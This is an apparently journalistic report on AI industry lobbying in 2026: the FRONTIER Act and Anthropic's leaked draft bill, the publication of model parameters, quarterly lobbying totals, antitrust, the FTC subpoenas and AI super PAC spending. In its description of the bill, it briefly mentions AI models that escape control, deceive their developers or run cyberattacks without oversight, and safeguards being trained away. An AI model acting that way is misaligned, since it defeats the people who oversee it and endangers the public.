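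Cama credits the industry's lobbying with at least keeping a national moratorium "at bay". That may overstate the lobbying's effect, since Trump was praising data center builders as "real doers" and was unlikely to sign a moratorium. Environmental groups were also divided over one. Food & Water Watch supports a moratorium but reported spending less than $5,000 on lobbying in the second quarter. The much larger Sierra Club had not endorsed one and mostly sought disclosure of how much electricity and water data centers use. H.R. 9019, a bill from Republican Chip Roy of Texas, would require some of that disclosure.

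Efforts to pause data centers advanced further at the state and local level, where federal lobbyists have no direct say. New York became the first state to enact a moratorium on large data centers. Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned them permanently, and Michigan, Nevada and Wisconsin put data center regulations on their ballots, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Lobbying Muscle Shifts To Statehouses As Local Battles Boil*. At least 20 projects, with $41 billion in planned investment, were canceled nationwide in the first quarter of 2026. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll of 1,000 people in August 2026, 65 percent said they would oppose an AI data center in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans.

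Local opponents complain about secrecy as well as noise, water and bills. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, told Hendrix that nondisclosure agreements often keep residents from learning how much power and water a project will use until officials have approved it. The Coalition replies that energy figures can reveal trade secrets, and Levi has argued that confidentiality may lead companies to tell local officials more. Confidentiality could have both effects, but telling officials more does little for residents who want to object before the vote.

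The industry's broader case rests on jobs, tax revenue and competition with China. In Virginia, the Coalition set up a nonprofit called Virginia Connects, which sent residents text messages and mailers and published videos on the benefits of data centers. Two have more than four million views each. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee, supports construction but told Politico that data center builders had not been good at "explaining the value to the communities", and that he could not see them getting to "just do whatever they want".

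## What the companies sought on rules for AI models

In 2026 Congress debated how much the federal government should oversee frontier models, and whether to limit states' power to do so. The main bill was H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. It would let the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model and would override some state AI laws. Anthropic privately offered lawmakers its own draft, which would make a model harder to block. After Politico published the text in October, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it.

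### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft also covered AI's effects on jobs. It would have required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, a summary by Samp, Tobey and colleagues at the law firm DLA Piper. Samp lobbied for OpenAI in 2025.

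Some advocacy groups objected to preempting state laws even if federal rules came with it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attempt but thought "the states should continue to lead on AI protections", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, strongly opposed the draft.

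On July 23 the sponsors, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the rules for frontier models as a separate bill. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, one of the Democrats, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill.

The preemption clause no longer had an end date, but it covered only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside evaluation of developers, and incident reports. States could still protect children from AI, regulate how businesses use it, and set terms for their own AI purchases. State attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over violations of the federal rules.

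The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and a second committee, and it was still pending in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted a committee vote that month. He also wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

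### What developers would have to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous three years, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Added duties |
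|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks; hire an outside auditor every year; report on the risks of models used inside the company; register with Commerce |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

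A developer could release a model without the government's approval. It would publish its own risk assessment by the day of release, and the licensed evaluator would follow a separate schedule. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would go further and require developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing program before deployment. President Trump's June 2026 executive order left such testing voluntary.

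Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, and the lawful activities of the federal government are exempt.

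Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. These incidents include theft of a model's parameters, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If lives were in immediate danger, the developer would also have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

The annual auditor would check whether a company has followed its own risk plan, while the licensed evaluator would judge whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. A company that followed a weak plan would pass the audit but could fail the evaluation. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, claims credit for the idea of the licensed evaluator in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

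The evaluator would apply a loose standard, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster but might also speed up drug research, the result depends on how much the evaluator values faster research, and two competent evaluators could disagree. The Commerce Department would have to write the minimum requirements for these assessments, so much of the bill's effect would depend on rules that do not exist yet and that companies could lobby to shape.

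Commerce could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

Each violation of the reporting and evaluation duties would cost up to $1 million, and every day would count as a new violation. The bill would bar lawsuits against licensed evaluators over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for willful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Developers would get no such immunity, and the bill would leave generally applicable state laws in place, so victims could presumably still sue a developer for negligence. A separate Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers.

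### How Commerce could block a model

In June 2026 Commerce had to rely on old export law to restrict Anthropic's models. The FRONTIER Act would give it a direct power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, in these steps:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decides there is no time.
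2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. Commerce then has 30 days to hold the hearing and reach a decision, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the secretary replaces it with a final order.
5. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it, but has to make a new finding each time.

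A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

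The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could not have used export controls for that purpose. He would have had to give at least a preliminary basis for his order and send Congress a copy within three days. His actual letter to Anthropic gave no reason. The limit applies only to action on that ground, so officials who cited a lesser danger to national security could still try to use other laws.

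### Anthropic's confidential draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill followed the company's Advanced AI Framework, which it had promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June. The spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on."

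Anthropic's draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Some coverage focused on those figures, including TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act uses the same ones. Anthropic's list of causes was somewhat shorter than the Act's. Politico's account of the draft mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

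The larger differences concern who evaluates models and who decides to block them.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators of the largest developers | Need a license from Commerce, which can revoke it | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| When a block begins | When the developer receives the order | When the court grants it |
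| The court's role | Can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators |
| State laws it would override | Those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | The same, plus state action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Later changes | Commerce writes standards and updates them | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

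Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that without licenses, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft would let the developer pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act sets the same condition for its annual auditors, but leaves the funding and conflict-of-interest rules for licensed evaluators to the Commerce Department. A licensed evaluator could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. However, the bill requires licenses only for evaluators of the very largest companies. Its annual auditors would not need a license, though they would need relevant expertise and could not have a financial interest in the developer.

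Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it would require the court to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it available. Commerce would already have to prove an imminent risk of mass casualties or huge damage, so this imbalance may matter less than it seems. But a judge who accepted that proof could still use the wording as a reason to refuse the order.

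Delay is a more serious problem. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have up to 72 hours to report it to Commerce, which would then have to build its own case and persuade a judge. Courts can act quickly in emergencies, but Anthropic waited 17 days for a preliminary injunction after suing over the Pentagon's ban in March. Someone could do a lot of damage with a dangerous model in that time. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and defend the decision afterward.

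The Pentagon's ban, the June export controls and Judge Lin's ruling in its favor gave Anthropic reasons to want a judge involved. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes him and agrees that the draft came from a company focused on protecting itself. Both readings can be right, because a court would protect developers from an arbitrary official but also slow down a competent one.

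Hashim argued that the draft might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The draft would bar other federal agencies and officials from suspending a model, and would bar state courts and legislatures from doing so over catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would also block other federal ways to suspend a model, but it would create a faster one.

Hashim reads both proposals as overriding state laws on frontier models, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The FRONTIER Act's wording leaves some doubt, since it bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and a state could argue that its existing law imposes none. Anthropic's draft would leave child safety and civil rights laws in place. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that a law displacing many state safety laws should at least create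 federal rules that can evolve. Under Anthropic's draft, stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

Hashim did find some parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act. He praised its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and the risks of AI that carries out AI research.

Within days, the criticism led Anthropic to tell lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption wording (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs and one of the lobbyists it added in the first quarter, admitted that the wording was "not precise enough". He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints, but he did not promise to license evaluators or to let Commerce block a model without a court.

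The leak also gave outsiders a rare look at what an AI company asks for in private. Anthropic's lobbying reports mention AI legislation and standards, but they do not show that the company wanted courts to decide whether to block a model.

### Publishing model parameters

A company that publishes a model's parameters gives up control of the model, because anyone with suitable computers can then run it, study it, adapt it to a new task or train it to ignore its safeguards. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could take the model offline in one night because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. If Anthropic had published the parameters, it could not have recalled the copies that other people had downloaded.

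Supporters of publication argue that it lets small companies and universities build on advanced AI without depending on a few suppliers. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and independent researchers can look for flaws that a developer missed or hid. Supporters also warn that if American companies stopped publishing, developers around the world would build on Chinese models.

Opponents of publishing models care most about misuse. A company that hosts its own model can block requests for help with a cyberattack, ban the user and improve its filters, but it loses all three defenses once the model is published. Supporters answer that the risk should be judged by how much a published model adds to what people can already do with search engines and other open models. That is a good argument for publishing a model much weaker than the best ones already available, but a poor one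 for publishing a model with new and dangerous abilities, because the developer cannot undo publication if it has misjudged the risk.

The federal government has mostly favored open models, whose parameters are published. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised monitoring the risks of these models but not restricting them yet. Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 encouraged companies to release them. Even the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule, since rescinded, would have controlled exports of model parameters only if they were unpublished.

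The FRONTIER Act would neither force developers to publish parameters nor ban publication. It deals with them in four ways:

- A large developer would have to explain in its risk plan how it protects unpublished parameters from theft.
- Theft or unauthorized changes would count as a critical safety incident, which the developer would report to Commerce.
- Publishing the parameters of an existing model could count as a "substantial modification". The developer would then have to publish a new report, with its assessment of catastrophic risk, no later than the parameters themselves.
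- A state could not make a developer give outside evaluators access to parameters as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk.

Under the bill, developers would mostly have to publish information about a model, such as its intended uses, the languages it supports and the results of risk tests, which isn't enough to run the model. Licensed evaluators might need to examine the model's parameters, but the developer could impose security and confidentiality rules. A company can therefore support transparency and still keep its most valuable asset secret, as Anthropic does.

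An emergency order would have limited force against a published model. It would cover altered versions of the model but bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would not bind a stranger running a downloaded copy independently. For an open model, the assessment before publication therefore matters more than the power to block it later.

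### Where the companies stand

The companies agree more about state laws than about federal control of models or the publication of parameters.

| | Federal rules and state laws | Publishing parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws; now proposes federal rules that would override some of them | Keeps Claude's parameters private |
| OpenAI | Asked the White House for preemption in 2025; opposes government limits on releases as a "long-term default" | Published two models in August 2025; keeps its leading models private |
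| Google | Pushed for the 2025 moratorium | Publishes its smaller Gemma models; keeps Gemini private |
| Meta | Objected in 2025 to a patchwork of state laws | Published its Llama models, but said in 2025 that it would be careful about what it published in future |
| Microsoft | Proposed federal licenses for the most capable models in 2023 | Publishes its small Phi models |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Wants one federal standard, aimed at harmful uses of AI and not at the development of models | Opposes restrictions on open models and invests in companies that make them |

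Each position suits the company's business. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that nobody else can run. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving Llama away. Mark Zuckerberg also argued in 2024 that open models would be safer as well as better for developers. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would struggle to pay for audits and lawyers. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would spare most of those start-ups. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, stressed this when it came out.

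Microsoft's position has been less consistent. A year and a half after it proposed licenses, its leaders and those of Andreessen Horowitz signed a joint statement supporting open models and light regulation for start-ups.

Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium on state laws because Congress had no federal rules ready to replace them. Anthropic's draft would supply some, so its position on preemption has changed less than it appears. Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, which would also override state laws, so they mainly criticized the draft's federal rules as weak.

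Companies also make their case in public. According to Saxena's article, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, appeared on a panel with Obernolte and the Democratic representative Sam Liccardo at a wireless industry conference in September. Public remarks at such an event do not count as lobbying contacts.

Rules that restrain one company at a time may not be enough if rivals can race ahead, but companies that agreed to delay their models together might face antitrust claims of collusion. Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

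### Copyright, distillation and chips

OpenAI's request for freedom to train on copyrighted material faces opposition from groups that also spend money on lobbying. The Recording Industry Association of America spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, also pays outside firms to lobby on AI.

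Music groups support the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright holders use a subpoena to find out whether a developer trained a model on their work. This would be another duty to disclose facts about a model without having to publish the model itself. So far, lawsuits have cost the companies more than legislation from Congress. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle the case.

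AI developers defend training on other people's books but object when competitors train on their models' answers. This practice, called distillation, can cost much less than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, and it has lobbied on the issue. The two disputes differ legally because Claude's users accept terms that forbid such copying. Even so, defending its own training on books makes it harder for a company to justify its objections to distillation.

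The FRONTIER Act addresses distillation only in emergencies. An emergency order against a model would also cover later models trained largely on its outputs. The same limit on who must comply would apply, so the order would do little against an unconnected company in China.

Congress could also slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has publicly opposed selling such chips to China, which puts him at odds with Nvidia.

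## July to October 2026: the third-quarter filings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Together they spent nearly $6 million. Those findings come from 24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report on the filings due October 20. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counted about $7.5 million for the same companies and months. Much of the difference is probably money that POGO counted twice.

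### The totals

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to the Semafor article *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Meta had spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, so this was not a record. To match its 2025 total of $26.29 million, it would have to spend about $7.3 million in the fourth quarter.

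| | July to September 2025 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million | No |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.36 million | less than Meta | – |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.57 million | less than Meta | – |
| Microsoft | $2 million | $2.69 million | less than Meta | – |
| Anthropic | $1.01 million | $1.97 million | $2.0 to $2.9 million | Yes |
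| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million | $1.9 to $2.8 million | Yes |
| OpenAI | $920,000 | $1.2 million | $1.2 to $2.1 million | Yes |

The ranges in the last three rows are calculations. Each company's low end is its previous record, which it beat. The three companies together spent less than $6 million, so each company's high end is $6 million minus the other two companies' low ends.

OpenAI had spent at least $3.4 million on federal lobbying by the end of September, more than the $2.99 million it reported for all of 2025. Anthropic had spent at least $5.5 million, compared with $3.13 million in all of 2025.

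Nvidia's spending rose by at least $650,000 from the second quarter, at least two fifths of the three companies' combined increase. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chip sales to China, so it is misleading to treat the $6 million as one industry's campaign for one set of policies. Anthropic's report for April to June lists three bills on chips and export controls: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Nvidia's reports also name chip bills, according to *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026). Some of the money probably paid for lobbyists who were working against each other.

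This was also the first full quarter after the Commerce Department's June export controls took Anthropic's models offline. The controls may have led Anthropic to spend more in Washington, but OpenAI and Nvidia also set records without losing a product that way. A general lobbying boom does not explain the records well either, since Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* found that some lobbying firms had record revenue in the quarter while others earned less than before.

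The companies had many AI bills to lobby on. The American Action Forum, a think tank, has listed at least 99 in the current Congress and classifies about half as aimed at "mitigating harms". Politico published Anthropic's leaked draft bill on October 16, after the third quarter had ended, so any lobbying to limit the damage from the leak belongs in the fourth-quarter filings.

### POGO's higher count

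POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), published the day after the filing deadline, found that the three companies spent 23 percent more on lobbying in the third quarter than in the second, and 61 percent more than in the third quarter of 2025. It put their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it spent in 2026.

Working backward from the percentages gives POGO's figures for the earlier quarters, which can then be compared with what the companies reported themselves.

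| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | POGO's count | Companies' own reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | about $4.7 million | $3.8 million | $0.8 million |
| April to June 2026 | about $6.1 million | $4.4 million | $1.7 million |
| July to September 2026 | about $7.5 million | nearly $6 million | over $1.5 million |
| January 2024 to September 2026 | about $37 million | about $28 million | about $9 million |

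(The $28 million assumes that Nvidia spent about $940,000 in the first quarter of 2026, as it had a year earlier.)

POGO must have counted something besides the companies' own reports. Those reports totaled $4.42 million for the second quarter, and a rise from that to $7.5 million would be 70 percent, not 23 percent.

The addition is most likely the income that outside lobbying firms reported from the same three clients. Other counts that include this income are also well above the companies' own totals. Adding three outside firms raises Ithildin's total for OpenAI from 2023 to 2025 by 39 percent, and POGO's count for the second quarter of 2026 is 38 percent above the companies' own total.

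The Washington Examiner put Anthropic's lobbying spending at $1.18 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $1.1 million in the fourth. The company itself reported $1.01 million and $840,000. It hired two more firms in the fourth quarter. One of its older firms, Aquia Group, accounts for about $60,000 a quarter, based on the $240,000 that Congress.wiki lists across four filings.

Nvidia's figures are harder to reconcile. CBS News had counted $10.5 million in lobbying by the company. Pritchard found that Nvidia itself reported $4.97 million for 2025, but could not find a source in the filings for another $3.7 million. The remaining $1.8 million or so presumably came from outside firms.

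If the $1.8 million was for 2025, it comes to about $450,000 a quarter. OpenAI paid its firms roughly $300,000 a quarter that year, based on the fees listed by the Revolving Door Project. With the $170,000 for Anthropic, the total for the third quarter of 2025 is about $0.9 million. That is close to the $0.8 million difference in the table, so outside firms explain the 2025 gap well. The difference had doubled by the second quarter of 2026, and outside firms would explain it only if their fees had doubled too. Anthropic's new firms make that plausible for Anthropic, but they are too small a part of the total to show whether fees doubled overall.

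Amended reports are another possible source of error in the $37 million. Legilist lists both the original and amended versions of Anthropic's second-quarter 2025 report, so anyone who added up every row would count that quarter's spending twice.

If POGO added the firms' income to the companies' own totals, which should already include it, it counted that money twice, and nearly $6 million is the better figure for the quarter. Correcting this would change the total more than the trend. The companies' own reports show that spending rose about a third from the second quarter, faster than POGO found, and about 55 percent from a year earlier, a little slower than POGO found. With either set of figures, roughly half of the money since 2024 was spent in 2026.

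### Why AI companies would lobby on antitrust

Gold's headline describes AI labs as talking about antitrust, the law that protects competition. This appears to be a new lobbying subject for Anthropic. Its second-quarter report lists no antitrust issue and no contact with the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law. Searching the filings by subject code won't reliably find antitrust lobbying, because the form uses the same code for antitrust and labor. Anthropic used that code in the second quarter, but only for issues involving AI and jobs.

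The labs most likely want permission to cooperate with one another on safety. The AI exemption that senators tried to add to the annual defense bill suggests this, and Anthropic had lobbied on that bill in both earlier quarters. But this evidence is indirect, and "antitrust" could instead mean complaints about the market power of large technology companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those companies and use their cloud services.

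Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by whether they harm competition more than they help it.

Public safety does not fit easily into that test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that pressure to cut prices would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, and courts could not consider whether competition was bad for a particular trade. AI developers who agreed to hold back their models because a race between them was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

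The risk depends on what the companies agree to do:

| Agreement between AI developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about a new jailbreak or cyberattack | Low, if they do not also share prices or product plans |
| Use the same safety test | Usually low, but higher if the test is designed to keep out smaller rivals |
| Delay new models until everyone's safeguards are ready | High, because competitors are agreeing on when to sell |
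| Limit how capable their models may become | High, because competitors are agreeing not to improve their products |

Even an agreement that a court would allow can be too risky to sign. A customer or rival that wins an antitrust suit can collect three times its losses, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges for the most serious violations.

Congress has made exceptions to antitrust law before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies exchange information about cyber threats. Under the Defense Production Act, companies have a defense against antitrust claims if they acted under a voluntary agreement that the government had approved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic.

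An exemption for sharing warnings would be fairly easy to defend. One that covered delays would be riskier, because the leading developers could use safety as a reason to keep a cheaper competitor off the market or to protect their own prices. Government supervision and an expiry date would reduce that danger. Congress could also avoid the problem by requiring every developer to wait, since a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals.

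The companies can legally lobby together for an exemption. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law generally does not stop competitors from jointly lobbying the government, even for a law that would reduce competition.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC was also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI that fall, over consumer protection rather than antitrust. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

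The agency was using its existing power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Internal documents about a safety incident could show whether a company's safeguards matched what it had told its customers, though the incident itself does not prove deception or unfairness.

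A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law, but it can seek an order that controls the company's conduct for years, with fines for breaking it. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

POGO's article on the third-quarter spending mentions the subpoenas as an example of how federal agencies can affect AI companies. The subpoenas are weak evidence about why the spending rose. The quarter ended on September 30, about two weeks before the FTC's confirmation, so the companies could not have been reacting to the publicity. They may have known about the investigation during the quarter, since it began in the summer, but most of what they spent responding to it would not appear in the lobbying reports, because answering a subpoena does not count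 as a lobbying contact.

Asking members of Congress to restrain the FTC would count as lobbying. Any such lobbying after the subpoenas became public would appear in the reports for October to December, which are due on January 20, 2027.

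## Election spending and the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, after super PACs focused on AI spent more than $70 million on House and Senate races. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a September study by a group that wants stricter campaign finance laws, counts over $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to these and other industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic each report spending between $1 million and $10 million a year on federal lobbying.

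### How the rules differ

Unlike lobbying, election spending can change who holds office. It can also influence incumbents who hope for a group's support or fear its attacks. Federal law lets a company spend unlimited amounts on lobbying but bars it from giving money to a candidate for Congress. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, companies have been able to pay for election ads that they do not coordinate with a candidate, usually by giving to a super PAC.

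| | Federal lobbying | Super PAC | Politically active nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Persuade officials | Elect or defeat candidates | Promote a cause; elections may not be its main activity |
| Where it reports | House and Senate | Federal Election Commission (FEC) | FEC, for election ads |
| Who pays | Names the client | Names donors of more than $200 | Usually does not name donors |
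| What the money was for | Lists issues but no position | Names the candidate and says whether the ad supports or opposes them | The same, for election ads |
| Timing | Every quarter | Within 24 or 48 hours for larger ad purchases | The same, for election ads |

Super PAC reports show more clearly than lobbying reports which side a spender is on, but they are less reliable about where the money came from. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit, which usually does not have to name its own donors. Critics call such funding "dark money".

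### The groups and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest industry network, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its arm Think Big backs Democrats, and another, American Mission, backs Republicans. The network follows the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which raised a large fund, supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few opponents. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (CNBC, 2026).

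Public First formed a few months later as a counterweight. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws. It also has an arm for each party. Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values backs Republicans. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026 and planned to spend in 50 to 60 races.

The two networks disagree less than viewers of their ads might think. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, accepts that federal law could override state laws if Congress adopts comprehensive rules.

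The donors include both companies and individuals. The table combines CNBC's and Stan's reporting with two other sources. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) is a guide to the groups and their results, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzes FEC records for The Intercept.

| Network | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; the AI search company Perplexity | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna ($25 million); investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway |
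| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million, to the nonprofit) | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic researchers |

News reports often link Leading the Future to OpenAI and name OpenAI's president and investors as the group's large donors, but not the company itself. The Campaign Legal Center lists OpenAI as a donor but does not separate the company's donations from its executives' in the $180 million total.

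Anthropic gave company money to Public First Action but barred the nonprofit from using it on elections. The group can spend it on educating the public about AI policy. The donation may still free other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check how much difference the restriction made.

Several smaller groups also spent money or announced plans to:

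- **Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together** attack candidates they consider too close to the AI industry. Guardrails gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions. Its stated goal is to make AI money "politically toxic".
- **You Can Push Back**, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, supports candidates who favor AI regulation.
- **Alliance for a Better Future** is a conservative group that supports pro-AI Republicans.
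- **Innovation Council Action** has ties to two of President Trump's advisers, according to ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026). It wants a single national framework for AI, as Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported in July.

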